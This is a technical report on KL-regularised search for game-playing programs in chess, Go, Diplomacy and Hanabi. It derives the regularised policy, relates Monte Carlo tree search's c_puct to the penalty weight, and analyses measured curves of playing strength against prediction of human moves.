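# Playing strength against human-likeness in KL-regularised game search: the measured curves

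## Strength, human-likeness and the regularised objective

Designers build game-playing programs to win or to play as people do. Human-like play matters when the program has to serve as a sparring partner or teammate. KL-regularised search methods combine the two goals by looking for moves with a good expected result while applying an adjustable penalty for departing from a model of human play. With a heavy penalty, the program plays much like the human model. Reducing the penalty to zero makes it play the best move it can find, and the settings in between trace a curve of playing strength against human-likeness.

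*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, by Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), measured playing strength and human-likeness in chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi. It also introduced the name piKL for this kind of search. Diplomacy is a seven-player game of alliance and conquest in which everyone moves at once. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own.

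The human model is a neural network trained by imitation learning. Given a position from a recorded human game, the network assigns a probability to every legal move, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the move the person played. In the formulas below, τ is the human model and τ(a) is the probability it assigns to move a. Some papers call the human model the "anchor policy" because the penalty keeps the search close to it.

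### Why imitation plays below the people it copies

A network trained on the games of 1900-rated chess players mostly plays below that level. The standard example is Maia, a set of networks that each copy the players in one rating band on the online server Lichess. Jacob and colleagues report that the strongest of the original Maia networks, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays hundreds of rating points below those players in everything except bullet games, where each side has very little time. Strength also increases much less from one network to the next than it does between the corresponding bands of players. In Go, networks that imitate masters have reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

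The likely reason is calculation. A strong player who sees a tempting capture checks a few replies and drops the idea if it loses a piece. An imitation network produces its probabilities in a single pass, so if the position resembles many others in which the capture was fine, the capture keeps a good share of the probability. In the conference version of the paper, Jacob and colleagues (2022) give occasional blunders as their example of how imitation falls short. Blunders also accumulate over a game. If a network blundered on an extra 2% of its moves compared with the people it copies (an invented figure), the chance of at least one extra blunder in 40 moves would be about 55%. The exception for bullet games fits this account, since people with no time to calculate also play on intuition.

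*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides more direct evidence from very strong players. Carlson trained a small additional network to correct the probabilities of Maia-3, the newest Maia network, using evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. For players rated 2500 to 2600, the corrections cut the average negative log probability of the human's move by less than half a percent. For players above 3000, the cut was 18.5% in blitz games, which last a few minutes a side, and the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The engine evaluations helped most, by 41%, in positions where Maia-3's favourite move fails to a tactic and the person avoided it. Those positions are ones where an engine would be expected to help, so the 41% figure is evidence about the mechanism but not about how often it matters. The group above 3000 also includes only 105 players. Still, Carlson removed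 the many accounts that belong to engines or that Lichess had flagged, and compared versions with and without engine evaluations on identical data, so the effect seems to come from human calculation rather than hidden computer play.

Imitation does not always produce this shortfall. The weakest Maia networks appear to outplay the people they copy when they run at low temperature, where a program nearly always picks its most probable move. Weak players err in many different ways, so no single error is likely enough to become the network's top choice. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, cite a similar result for another network trained on human games. They also tested their own program, Allie, in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The version whose search budget varied with the time a person would need for the move came within 49 rating points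 of its opponents' level on average. Against players rated 2500, it matched their strength much better than the versions with no search.

### Why self-play programs surprise people

Programs such as AlphaZero learn by playing against themselves, without human game records, and their training rewards only the result. When two moves are worth nearly the same, this reward does not favour the one a person would play. People choose between such moves by habit, by what they were taught, or by what they can follow on the board. Other self-play moves differ from the human choice because they are better, for reasons too deep for a person to find.

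Jacob and colleagues measured how often a network's top-ranked move matched the move played in professional Go games. Three networks from KataGo, a leading open-source program trained by self-play, matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a network trained to imitate human players. The KataGo networks range from upper-amateur to superhuman level. Excess strength therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since even an amateur-level network plays unlike people if it never learned from them.

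In chess and Go, it doesn't matter if a move is strange as long as it wins, but in games with partners it can matter. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local convention about who goes first, whatever rule it would have worked out with copies of itself. Hanabi hints and Diplomacy alliances are somewhat similar, so in those games human-likeness is partly a component of strength.

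### The two axes

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, already started from the premise that strength and human-likeness are separate quantities, and said that the relation between them was not yet well understood. Each has its own measures.

The simplest measure of strength in a two-player game is the win rate against a fixed opponent, with a draw counting as half a win. Elo ratings put many opponents on one scale. A player rated d points above another has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a difference of 100 points and 91% for 400. Diplomacy has seven players, so the measure is a player's average share of the score, which is 1/7, or about 14.3%, when all play equally well. In Hanabi, the players earn a single team score between 0 and 25.

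Researchers measure human-likeness by comparing a program's moves with those in recorded human games. Top-1 accuracy is the share of human moves that match the program's most probable move. The best published figure for chess across a wide range of ratings is 57.1%, which Maia-3 achieved on a set of 884,049 blitz positions (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*). No program could reach 100%, because two people with the same rating will often play different moves in the same position.

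Top-1 accuracy considers only the program's most probable move, so a program that gives that move 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%. Cross-entropy also takes the probabilities into account. It is the average of −ln π(h), where h is the human's move and π(h) is the probability the program gave it, and lower is better. Some papers, such as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which predicts the moves of individual chess players, report perplexity, the exponential of this average. The Maia network for 1900-rated players has a cross-entropy of 1.44 on the moves of players in that rating band. This gives a perplexity of about 4.2, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among four moves. If a program always plays one move with certainty, its cross-entropy is infinite once any human plays a different move.

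Each setting of the penalty and the search budget is an operating point, with one value for strength and one for human-likeness. A point is dominated if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. There is no reason to use a dominated point if only these two measures matter. The measured points that no other measured point dominates form the Pareto frontier. There is no trade-off if the frontier is a single point. If it slopes steeply, a small gain in strength comes with a large loss of human-likeness.

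Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals, and their architecture did improve on earlier work in both respects. But the improvements came from two different networks with that architecture. Maia-3, trained on human games, produced the move-matching result, while Leela-CF, trained on self-play games, produced the gain in strength. Neither network has to be both strong and human-like. Studying the trade-off requires measuring both qualities in the same program, using an objective that contains both.

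### The objective and its solution

Take a single decision. Let Q(a) be the expected result of move a, as estimated by search or by a network that predicts outcomes, and let π be the policy to choose, that is, a probability for each move. The regularised objective is

expected value − λ · KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/τ(a)),

with both sums running over the legal moves. The KL divergence is zero when π equals τ and grows as π moves probability to places where τ has little. The regularisation weight λ is the price of one unit of it, in the same units as Q.

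The maximum has a closed form. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero, and requiring that the probabilities sum to one, gives ln(π(a)/τ(a)) = Q(a)/λ + constant, and so

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all moves. The search, in other words, reweights the human model. The formula is perhaps easiest to read as odds: if one move is better than another by exactly λ, the regularised policy multiplies the human odds between them by e, about 2.7. Value differences much smaller than λ hardly register, and differences several times larger override human habit.

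When λ is very large, all the exponential factors are close to 1 and π is close to the human model. As λ falls towards zero, the factor of the best move outgrows all others. At λ = 0 the formula is undefined, but the objective reduces to expected value, so the solution is unregularised search, which plays the move with the highest Q regardless of how likely a human is to play it.

Under the regularised objective, a move to which the human model gives zero probability keeps zero probability at every positive λ, however good it is. This is a mild restriction, at least with current chess models. Carlson found that even for players rated above 3000, the human's move was among Maia-3's sixteen most probable moves in 99.7% of decisions. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the results. If one program scores a loss as 0 and a win as 1, and another scores them as −1 and 1, the second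 needs a λ twice as large to produce the same behaviour. A λ of 0.1 in one game therefore cannot be compared with a λ of 0.1 in another.

Language-model research uses the same formula, with a reward in place of the game result and the original model in place of τ. Some of the theory below comes from that research. The game programs only approximate the formula. Monte Carlo tree search, the method used for chess and Go, corresponds to a penalty on the reversed divergence KL(τ‖π), with a constant called c_puct in place of λ. The piKL-Hedge algorithm for Diplomacy uses the same direction as the formula. Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form of the penalty critical for their purposes.

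### An example with three moves

Suppose a position offers three moves, A, B and C. People mostly play A: the human model gives τ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The search finds that the popular move is the worst and the rare one the best, with winning chances Q = (0.50, 0.55, 0.60). A program that samples from the human model then has an expected value of 0.525. The closed form gives these policies:

| λ | Probability of A, B, C | Expected value | KL(π‖τ) | Most probable move |
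|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (human model) | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.525 | 0 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.538 | 0.068 | A |
| 0.03 | 0.12, 0.32, 0.56 | 0.572 | 0.79 | C |
| 0 (unregularised) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.600 | 2.30 | C |

At λ = 0.1 the program is already stronger than the human model. It has shifted some probability from A towards B and C, but A is still its most probable move, so its top-1 accuracy in this position is unchanged. The gain is only 1.3 percentage points on one move, but such gains can add up over the dozens of moves in a game.

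The most probable move changes only when λ drops below about 0.072, where B overtakes A. By then the expected value has reached 0.544, a quarter of the way from the human model to the best possible play, with no change in top-1 accuracy. Below about 0.046, C becomes the most probable move. Top-1 accuracy in a single position therefore stays flat and then jumps. Over many thousands of positions, the jumps come at different values of λ, so the measured curve is a smooth average of them.

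Lowering the temperature is no substitute for search here. A program that always plays the human model's most likely move gets 0.50, less than the 0.525 from sampling, because that move is the mistake. Lowering the temperature helps when people's errors are spread over many different moves, but here most people make the same one.

### The curve that theory predicts

V is the expected value of the regularised policy, and K is its KL divergence from τ. Since the policy maximises V − λK, a tiny change in policy leaves V − λK unchanged to first order, so dV = λ·dK. The slope of the curve, the value gained per unit of KL, is therefore λ. The curve is vertical at the human model, where λ is infinite, and flattens steadily until it is level at unregularised search.

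No policy lies above this curve. If one had the same K and a higher V, it would also have a higher V − λK, and the regularised policy would not have been the maximum. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that maximising value under a fixed limit on KL gives a policy of the same form, with λ as the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. A sweep over λ therefore traces the Pareto frontier of value and KL exactly.

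In the three-move example, the value gained per unit of KL falls quickly as λ decreases. It averages 0.19 between the human model and λ = 0.1, 0.047 between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.03, and 0.019 between λ = 0.03 and λ = 0, a tenth of the first rate.

There is a simple approximation for the beginning of the curve. For large λ, the closed form reduces to

π(a) ≈ τ(a) · (1 + (Q(a) − average Q)/λ),

where the average is over the human model's moves. The gain in value is then about Var(Q)/λ, with the variance also taken under the human model, and the divergence is about Var(Q)/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

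gain ≈ √(2 · Var(Q) · KL).

Small gains in strength grow with the square root of the KL, so half of a given small gain requires only a quarter of the KL. In the example, Var(Q) is 0.001125, and at λ = 0.1 the formula gives a gain of 0.0123, while the true gain is 0.0130.

The variance also determines where the program departs from human play. In a quiet position, where the moves people consider are worth about the same, Var(Q) is close to zero and the policy stays close to the human model even at a modest λ. In a sharp position, where one natural move wins and another loses, the same λ produces a large correction. With a single λ, most of the KL divergence from the human model therefore comes from positions where human errors are serious.

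Further from the human model, the square-root formula is only a rough guide. Mroueh proves that √(2σ²·KL) is an upper limit on the gain if the values under τ have tails no heavier than a bell curve's. In that proof, σ² is a constant that can be larger than the variance. If σ² is the variance itself, the formula is an approximation and the true gain can exceed it, as it does in the example. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) give an exact expression in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*: the gain equals λ times the sum of the two divergences, KL(π‖τ) and KL(τ‖π). At λ = 0.1 these are 0.068 and 0.062, and a tenth of their sum is 0.0130, which matches the gain. The researchers present this as a refutation of the square-root law, but the two results agree close to the human model because the two divergences are nearly equal there.

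### Why measured curves can bend

The regularised objective balances value against distance from the human model, while experiments measure playing strength and agreement with moves that real people made. The predicted curve is a strict trade-off between strength and agreement only if we assume that being human-like means being close to the human model and that the value estimates are right.

Suppose that both hold, and that people choose exactly as τ does. Then any other policy π has a cross-entropy higher than τ's by KL(τ‖π). In the example, cross-entropy rises from 0.90 for the human model to 0.96 at λ = 0.1 and 1.67 at λ = 0.03. Every gain in strength raises cross-entropy, even where top-1 accuracy has not yet changed.

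Now suppose people differ from the model and play A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, because some of them calculate and notice that A is inferior. The cross-entropy on their moves is 1.022 for the human model and 1.009 for the regularised policy at λ = 0.1. The regularised policy is stronger than the human model and also predicts people better, so the human model is a dominated point.

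Lowering λ slightly, starting from the human model, reduces cross-entropy whenever the moves people actually play have a higher average Q than the moves the model plays. Cross-entropy keeps falling until the program's expected value equals that of the people, then rises. In the example, the minimum is at a λ of about 0.165, where both values are 0.5325. Some search should therefore make the human model both stronger and more human-like when it plays worse than the people it imitates, as the stronger Maia networks seem to. The strict trade-off should return if the model already plays as well as they do. The best-predicting λ should also be smaller for players who outplay the model by more.

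The assumption about values can fail too. In the three-move example, if the search has overlooked a reply to C, that move might be worth 0.50 instead of the estimated 0.60. The program would still compute the policies in the table, but their true expected values would be 0.515 for the human model, 0.518 at λ = 0.1, 0.516 at λ = 0.03 and 0.500 at λ = 0. As λ falls, strength peaks at about λ = 0.056 and then declines. Unregularised search is both weaker and less human-like than the human model, and every λ below the peak is dominated, at least if human-likeness means closeness to the model.

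Overestimates do this damage because a small λ moves probability towards the move with the highest estimate, which is often the most overestimated one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for language models, the harm from reward errors grows as the errors get larger and as λ falls. Mroueh describes earlier experiments in which the true reward got worse as the model drifted from its starting point, even though the estimated reward kept improving. In chess and Go, a deeper search can correct many such errors. Diplomacy and Hanabi have a source of error that depth alone does not remove. In those games the value of a move depends on what the other players do next, so a search that predicts their moves badly misjudges the values of its own moves.

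## Chess and Go: changing the weight on the human model

Of the four games, chess and Go are the easiest for measuring the trade-off, because both players see the whole board and take turns. Jacob and colleagues used an existing algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, which is the method behind AlphaZero. They ran it with networks trained on human games and varied c_puct, the constant that corresponds to λ.

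### How the tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. Each playout starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds that position and runs the network on it. The network outputs the human model's move probabilities τ and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program then adds this estimate to the record of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. Each move a therefore has a visit count N(a), the number of playouts that went through it, and a value Q(a), the average of their estimates.

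A formula called the PUCT rule decides which way a playout goes. In every position on the way down, the playout takes the move with the highest score

Q(a) + c_puct · τ(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus in proportion to the human model's probability. It shrinks whenever the move gets another visit and grows slowly while other moves get theirs. If c_puct is large, the bonus dominates and the visits spread over the moves roughly as τ does. If c_puct is small, even slight differences in value decide where the visits go.

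After the last playout, the program's policy is each move's share of the visits at the root. The values influence the final choice only by changing how many visits each move gets.

A move with no visits has no average value, so the program needs a substitute for Q(a). Some programs count an unvisited move as a loss, while others use the current average of the position. Jacob and colleagues used the plain average over the visited moves in the same position. With 50 playouts, most legal moves are never visited, so the choice of substitute affects the result, and a c_puct of 2 may behave differently in their program than in another.

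### From c_puct to λ

The PUCT rule is a handmade formula, and nothing in it looks like a KL penalty. The connection comes from Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), who showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that the visit shares approximately solve the problem

maximise Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ · KL(τ‖π), with λ = c_puct · √N / (k + N).

Here k is a constant that stops mattering when N is large. The divergence is the reverse of the one in the earlier closed form.

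At the maximum of the objective, shifting a little probability from one move to another cannot increase it, so the benefit of extra probability must be the same for every move. Differentiating the objective gives that benefit as Q(a) + λ·τ(a)/π(a). If the visit count in the PUCT score is written as a share of the total, counting one extra visit for every legal move, the score becomes exactly the same expression, with k equal to the number of legal moves. Each playout therefore goes to the most under-visited move, and the visit lowers that move's score. The shares move towards the point where all the scores are equal, which is the solution of the regularised problem.

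Setting the common score to α and solving for the policy gives

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Like the exponential formula, this reweights the human model, but it treats bad moves more gently. A move that is worse than the best one by an amount λ keeps at least half of its human probability, and a move worse by 5λ keeps at least a sixth. In the exponential formula, a gap of 5λ cuts the odds against the best move by a factor of about 150. Tree search at a given λ is therefore slower to give up a popular blunder.

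The earlier example with three moves shows how closely the visits match the formula. The human model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their winning chances of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 become 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1. With c_puct = 1.4 and the values held fixed, applying the PUCT rule 49 times, starting with A, gives the three moves 21, 16 and 12 visits, or shares of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24. The formula with k = 0 gives the same shares to two decimals. The exponential formula at the same λ gives 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20.

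In a real search, the visit shares match the exact solution less closely, because the values change as the tree grows and there are many more moves. Grill and colleagues prove that, for a fixed solution, no visit share is off by more than (m − 1)/(m + N), where m is the number of legal moves and N is the number of visits. With 49 visits, this limit is 0.37 for 30 legal moves and 0.88 for the 362 moves of an empty Go board, so the guarantee is of almost no use with so few visits. In their experiments on the video game Ms Pacman, however, which has at most 18 actions, choosing actions from the exact solution instead of the visit shares made no noticeable difference at 50 playouts.

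Jacob and colleagues appear to make two slips in stating this result. They write the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward the search for moving away from the human model, and their main text has λ growing in proportion to √N. Grill and colleagues use a minus sign and a λ that falls roughly as 1/√N. The appendix to Jacob and colleagues' paper also has λ falling with N, and this report uses that form. When c_puct stays the same, more playouts weaken the human model's influence, whereas the main text's formula implies that they strengthen it.

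Jacob and colleagues set k to 0. One of their 50 playouts goes to the root, which leaves 49 for the moves, so λ = c_puct·7/49 = c_puct/7. Setting k to the number of legal moves would make λ about eight times smaller on an empty Go board, and they found that this setting fits the search's actual behaviour less well at so few visits.

### The networks and the games

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three of the networks from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*: Maia1100, Maia1500 and Maia1900. Each was trained on about 10 million Lichess games between players whose ratings fell in the 100-point band starting at the number in its name. The accuracy tests left out the first ten half-moves of each game, where players mostly repeat known openings, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

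For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 from 2015 and 2016. Without search, it predicted 57.8% of the professionals' moves, compared with 57.7% for the best earlier network tested on that collection, so the gains from search in Go are measured against a strong baseline.

The value estimates also came from human games. Each network has a second output, trained to predict the result of the game from the position, so no part of the program was trained on self-play or a strong engine. For Maia1900, the value of a position is roughly how well a 1900-rated player does from it against another 1900-rated player. Setting a trap that such players usually fall into therefore leads to a high value even if the trap is unsound, which may help keep the search close to human judgement.

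To measure strength, Jacob and colleagues ran 1,000 games at each setting between the network with search and the same network without it. Both sides sampled their moves from their policies. In Go, a separate program, KataGo, determined when a game was over and who had won, because networks that imitate people pass as early as people do, before a simple program can count the score.

### The measured curves

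The next table shows the full sweep for Maia1900 and the Go network. Accuracy is top-1, measured on the moves of 1900-rated players in chess and of professionals in Go. The λ column is calculated from c_puct/7, halved to express it in percentage points of expected score, where a loss is 0 and a win is 100. The Elo columns are also calculated, by converting each win rate into a lead over the network without search.

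| c_puct | λ (points) | Chess accuracy | Chess win rate | Chess Elo lead | Go accuracy | Go win rate | Go Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no search | – | 53.2% | – | 0 | 57.8% | – | 0 |
| 10 | 71 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 166 | 58.1% | 73.2% | 175 |
| 5 | 36 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 235 | 58.3% | 80.5% | 246 |
| 2 | 14 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 346 | 58.5% | 87.6% | 340 |
| 1 | 7 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 429 | 58.1% | 94.6% | 497 |
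| 0.5 | 3.6 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 491 | 57.1% | 96.4% | 571 |

Strength rises all the way down the table, while accuracy rises and then falls, peaking at c_puct = 2 in both games. At that setting the program is about 340 Elo points stronger than the human model and predicts people's moves more accurately, by 1.1 percentage points in chess and 0.7 in Go. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.1 points or less, so these gains are small but larger than the noise. Jacob and colleagues compared the settings on the test games, which slightly overstates the accuracy of the best one, but the smooth rise and fall on either side of it suggests that chance had little effect.

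In both games, c_puct = 2 dominates the human model alone and the settings 10 and 5. The measured Pareto frontier consists of the settings 2, 1 and 0.5. At c_puct = 1, the search is more than 400 Elo points stronger than the human model alone and slightly more accurate. Accuracy drops below that of the human model only at 0.5, by 0.8 points in chess and 0.7 in Go.

The trade-off begins beyond c_puct = 2, and it steepens quickly:

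| Step | Elo gained | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy lost per 100 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, c_puct 2 to 1 | 83 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chess, c_puct 1 to 0.5 | 62 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Go, c_puct 2 to 1 | 158 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Go, c_puct 1 to 0.5 | 74 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

In each game, accuracy falls around four or five times as much for the same gain in strength on the second step as on the first. The exact ratios are unreliable because, when one side wins more than 90% of the games, a small error in the win rate becomes a large one in Elo. The published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 21 and 26 Elo points for the chess steps and about 29 and 38 for the Go steps. Halving c_puct again might reduce accuracy much more for very little gain in strength, but the sweep stops at 0.5.

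The losses are modest in absolute terms. Half a percentage point is one extra mismatch in 200 moves, or about one in every five 40-move games. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 in chess adds roughly one mismatch every two games. Top-1 accuracy does not distinguish between a natural alternative that another player of the same rating might well have chosen and a move that no such player would consider.

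At c_puct = 0.5, the Go program still matches 57.1% of the professionals' moves, compared with 35% to 43% for the self-play KataGo networks, so the sweep covers only the part of the curve close to human play. It does not include a run of this search without regularisation. Setting c_puct near zero would be a poor substitute at 50 playouts, because there would be almost no exploration bonus to spread the visits. The search would tend to settle on the first move that looked good, and strength might well drop.

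### How the best setting depends on the players

Search improves move prediction more for strong players than for weak ones. The table below lists the top-1 accuracy of each Maia network on players from its own rating band.

| c_puct | Maia1100 | Maia1500 | Maia1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
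| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

At their best settings, Maia1100 gains 0.2 points, Maia1500 gains 0.5 and Maia1900 gains 1.1. The best c_puct is 5 for the two weaker bands and 2 for the strongest, although for Maia1500 the results at 5 and 2 are too close to separate. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the λ that predicts best is smaller when people outplay their model by more. It also fits the idea that stronger players notice smaller differences in value.

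The accuracy lost by going too far also depends on the players being modelled. At c_puct = 0.5, Maia1100 is 3.7 points below its accuracy without search, while Maia1900 is only 0.8 points below. Search removes many mistakes that 1100-rated players make but 1900-rated players seldom do. A program meant to resemble beginners therefore starts to lose much accuracy far sooner than one meant to resemble club players, at least when the change is measured in c_puct. Jacob and colleagues ran their matches only with Maia1900, so it is unknown how much strength each step would add for Maia1100 or Maia1500.

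They also used each network to predict the moves of players in all the other bands. Search helped most when those players were stronger than the ones the network had learned from. The way search changes Maia1500's moves therefore partly resembles the difference between a 1500-rated player and a better one. This is a stronger result than a gain on a network's own band, because search moved the predictions toward the better players' moves with no information about those players beyond the value estimates and the positions it examined.

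Thinking time has a similar effect. For players in the 1900 band, search at the best c_puct improved accuracy by 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player, 1.3 with five minutes and 1.7 with ten. In games that also added time after each move, the gain was 1.4 points at three minutes plus two seconds per move, 2.0 at five minutes plus three seconds, and 2.2 at fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds.

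In the 1500 band, the gain grew from 0.2 points in three-minute games to between 0.5 and 0.9 in the slower ones. The slowest games are rare in the data, and the accuracies behind the 2.2-point figure have a standard error of about 0.56, so the difference between 2.0 and 2.2 is not meaningful. The rise from the fastest games to the slow ones is more credible because it appears in both bands.

### Checks with cross-entropy and a lower temperature

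Jacob and colleagues computed the cross-entropy on the same human moves to find out whether search improves the whole distribution and not only the program's first choice. They could not use the visit shares because some moves that people played had no visits, which makes the cross-entropy infinite. Instead, they ran the search as usual and put its final values into the regularised problem, with k = 0, to get a smooth policy in which every move that the human model allows has some probability.

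| c_puct | Maia1500 | Maia1900 | Go network |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 1.476 | 1.440 | 1.388 |
| 10 | 1.469 | 1.429 | 1.362 |
| 5 | 1.465 | 1.422 | 1.359 |
| 2 | 1.470 | 1.418 | 1.362 |
| 1 | 1.504 | 1.443 | 1.391 |
| 0.5 | 1.598 | 1.529 | 1.478 |

Cross-entropy follows nearly the same pattern as accuracy. It falls at first and then rises, and at the best setting it is lower than the human model's by 0.011 for Maia1500, 0.022 for Maia1900 and 0.029 in Go. The largest standard error is 0.0033. These improvements are small. For Maia1900, perplexity only falls from 4.22 to 4.13.

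The stronger settings do worse on cross-entropy than on accuracy. At c_puct = 1, where accuracy was still above that of the human model, the cross-entropy of Maia1900 and of the Go network is about the same as the human model's or slightly worse. At 0.5 it is worse by about 0.09 in both games, which is about four times the largest improvement in chess and three times the largest in Go. At that setting, a program's top move still matches the human move almost as often as before, but the program gives too little probability to the other moves people play. The range of settings that improve both strength and human-likeness therefore ends near c_puct = 1 by cross-entropy, and a little beyond it by top-1 accuracy. The comparison is slightly inexact because the matches used the visit shares, while the cross-entropy was calculated from the smooth policy.

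Part of search's lead in win rate at c_puct = 10 could come from excluding unlikely moves rather than from looking ahead. At a temperature of 1, the network without search samples from its full distribution, including moves it gives a probability of 1% or less. Each of these moves is rare, but together they come up regularly, and some are terrible. With search and a large c_puct, a move below about 2% may get none of the 49 visits, and then the program never plays it.

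Jacob and colleagues repeated the matches at a temperature of 0.3, which nearly eliminates unlikely moves for both sides. At c_puct = 10, the win rate fell from 72.2% to 62.4% in chess and from 73.2% to 63.3% in Go, about half of the lead in Elo terms. At c_puct = 2, the win rates were still 86.1% and 85.3%, and at 1 and 0.5 they hardly changed. Eliminating unlikely moves probably explains much of the gain at the weakest search settings, but little of it from c_puct = 2 down. The dominated points remain dominated because the win rates keep the same order and lowering the temperature does not change a program's top choice.

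### Why search improves the prediction of people

Jacob and colleagues attribute the gain to the calculation that imitation leaves out. KataGo's developers make the same point about a later Go network, which was trained on games by human players of all ranks and released in July 2024 (KataGo, *Extra Networks*). In the release notes, they compare its raw predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and expect them to be less accurate for strong amateurs and professionals, who read ahead sharply. A search of fifty playouts adds a little of that reading.

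The rating and time-control results both support this account. Search helps more with stronger players and in slower games, where people have the skill or the time to calculate. If it only smoothed out random errors in the network, it should help about as much with players rated 1100 as with those rated 1900, and as much in fast games as in slow ones. Neither comparison is an experiment, though, and people who choose long games may differ from those who choose short ones in ways other than thinking time, even at the same rating.

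Search only has this effect at the right settings. Jacob and colleagues report that in 2020 McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that tree search with a standard chess engine's parameters clearly reduced accuracy instead. The lower rows of the tables suggest how both results can be true. Engine parameters are chosen only for strength, and a search that gives small differences in value too much weight for the players being modelled predicts their moves less accurately than no search.

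A better network can provide some of the accuracy that search added. Zhang and colleagues compared their network Allie, without search, with the Maia network closest to the players' rating for each position. Allie predicted 55.7% of the moves and Maia 51.6%. Allie's 4.1-point gain came from a larger network that also takes in the earlier moves of the game, whereas search had added at most 1.1 points to a Maia network in its own rating band. Some of the gain from search may reflect the limits of the 2020 networks more than human planning, and an equally careful sweep on a newer human model could find a smaller gain. Some gain would probably remain for very strong players, since Carlson's corrections from engine evaluations still helped Maia-3 with players above 3000.

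### What counts as strong

Much of the 346-point Elo lead over Maia1900 only makes up for that network being hundreds of points weaker than the people it imitates. The program at c_puct = 2 might play at about the level of a 1900-rated person, or somewhat below or above. Jacob and colleagues did not test it against people, and they claim only that a well-tuned search would match such players better than the network alone does. The same applies to Go, where the search starts from a network that imitates professionals but plays less well than they do.

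The Elo figures may also be too high. The search uses τ to decide which of the opponent's replies to examine, and in these matches the opponent was τ itself, so the search had a nearly perfect model of the player it faced. Against a person, or a program that plays differently, it would sometimes use its few playouts on replies that never come, and the same setting would probably gain less. All the settings had this advantage, however, so it casts more doubt on the size of the leads than on their order.

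Strength and human-likeness thus improve together only over a limited range, from a program that plays worse than the people whose moves it predicts to one that perhaps plays about as well. The sweep does not identify a program that plays clearly better than those people and still predicts their moves well. The chess program might have become stronger than them at c_puct = 0.5, but at that setting both measures of human-likeness fall below those of the human model. Zhang and colleagues later tested a human-trained network with 50 playouts in games against people, but they used only one setting of the search constant, so their games cannot show where the program becomes stronger either.

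## Chess and Go: changing the amount of search

Every setting in the chess and Go sweep by Jacob and colleagues used 50 playouts. Designers usually strengthen a program by letting it search longer and weaken it by shortening the search. In Monte Carlo tree search, changing the number of playouts also changes how closely the program follows the human model.

### Two effects of adding playouts

If c_puct stays the same, λ falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of playouts, because the PUCT rule gives each move a bonus proportional to √N / (1 + N(a)). If the number of playouts quadruples and every move keeps its share of the visits, √N doubles and N(a) quadruples, so the bonus halves. The values do not shrink, so a given difference in value counts for twice as much relative to the human model.

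The table below gives λ for several search budgets, using the earlier formula with k = 0. As before, λ is in percentage points of expected score.

| Playouts | λ at c_puct = 2 (points) | c_puct with that λ at 50 playouts | c_puct that keeps λ at 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 14 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 7 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 800 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 8.1 |

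A program with c_puct = 2 and 800 playouts has about the same λ as one with c_puct = 0.5 and 50 playouts. Increasing playouts from 50 to 200 and then 800 moves λ through the same values that Jacob and colleagues reached by lowering c_puct from 2 to 1 and then 0.5. In their sweep, those two reductions together lowered Maia1900's accuracy by 1.9 points and Maia1100's by 3.4 points. Changing the number of playouts therefore also changes λ, unless c_puct rises with the square root of that number.

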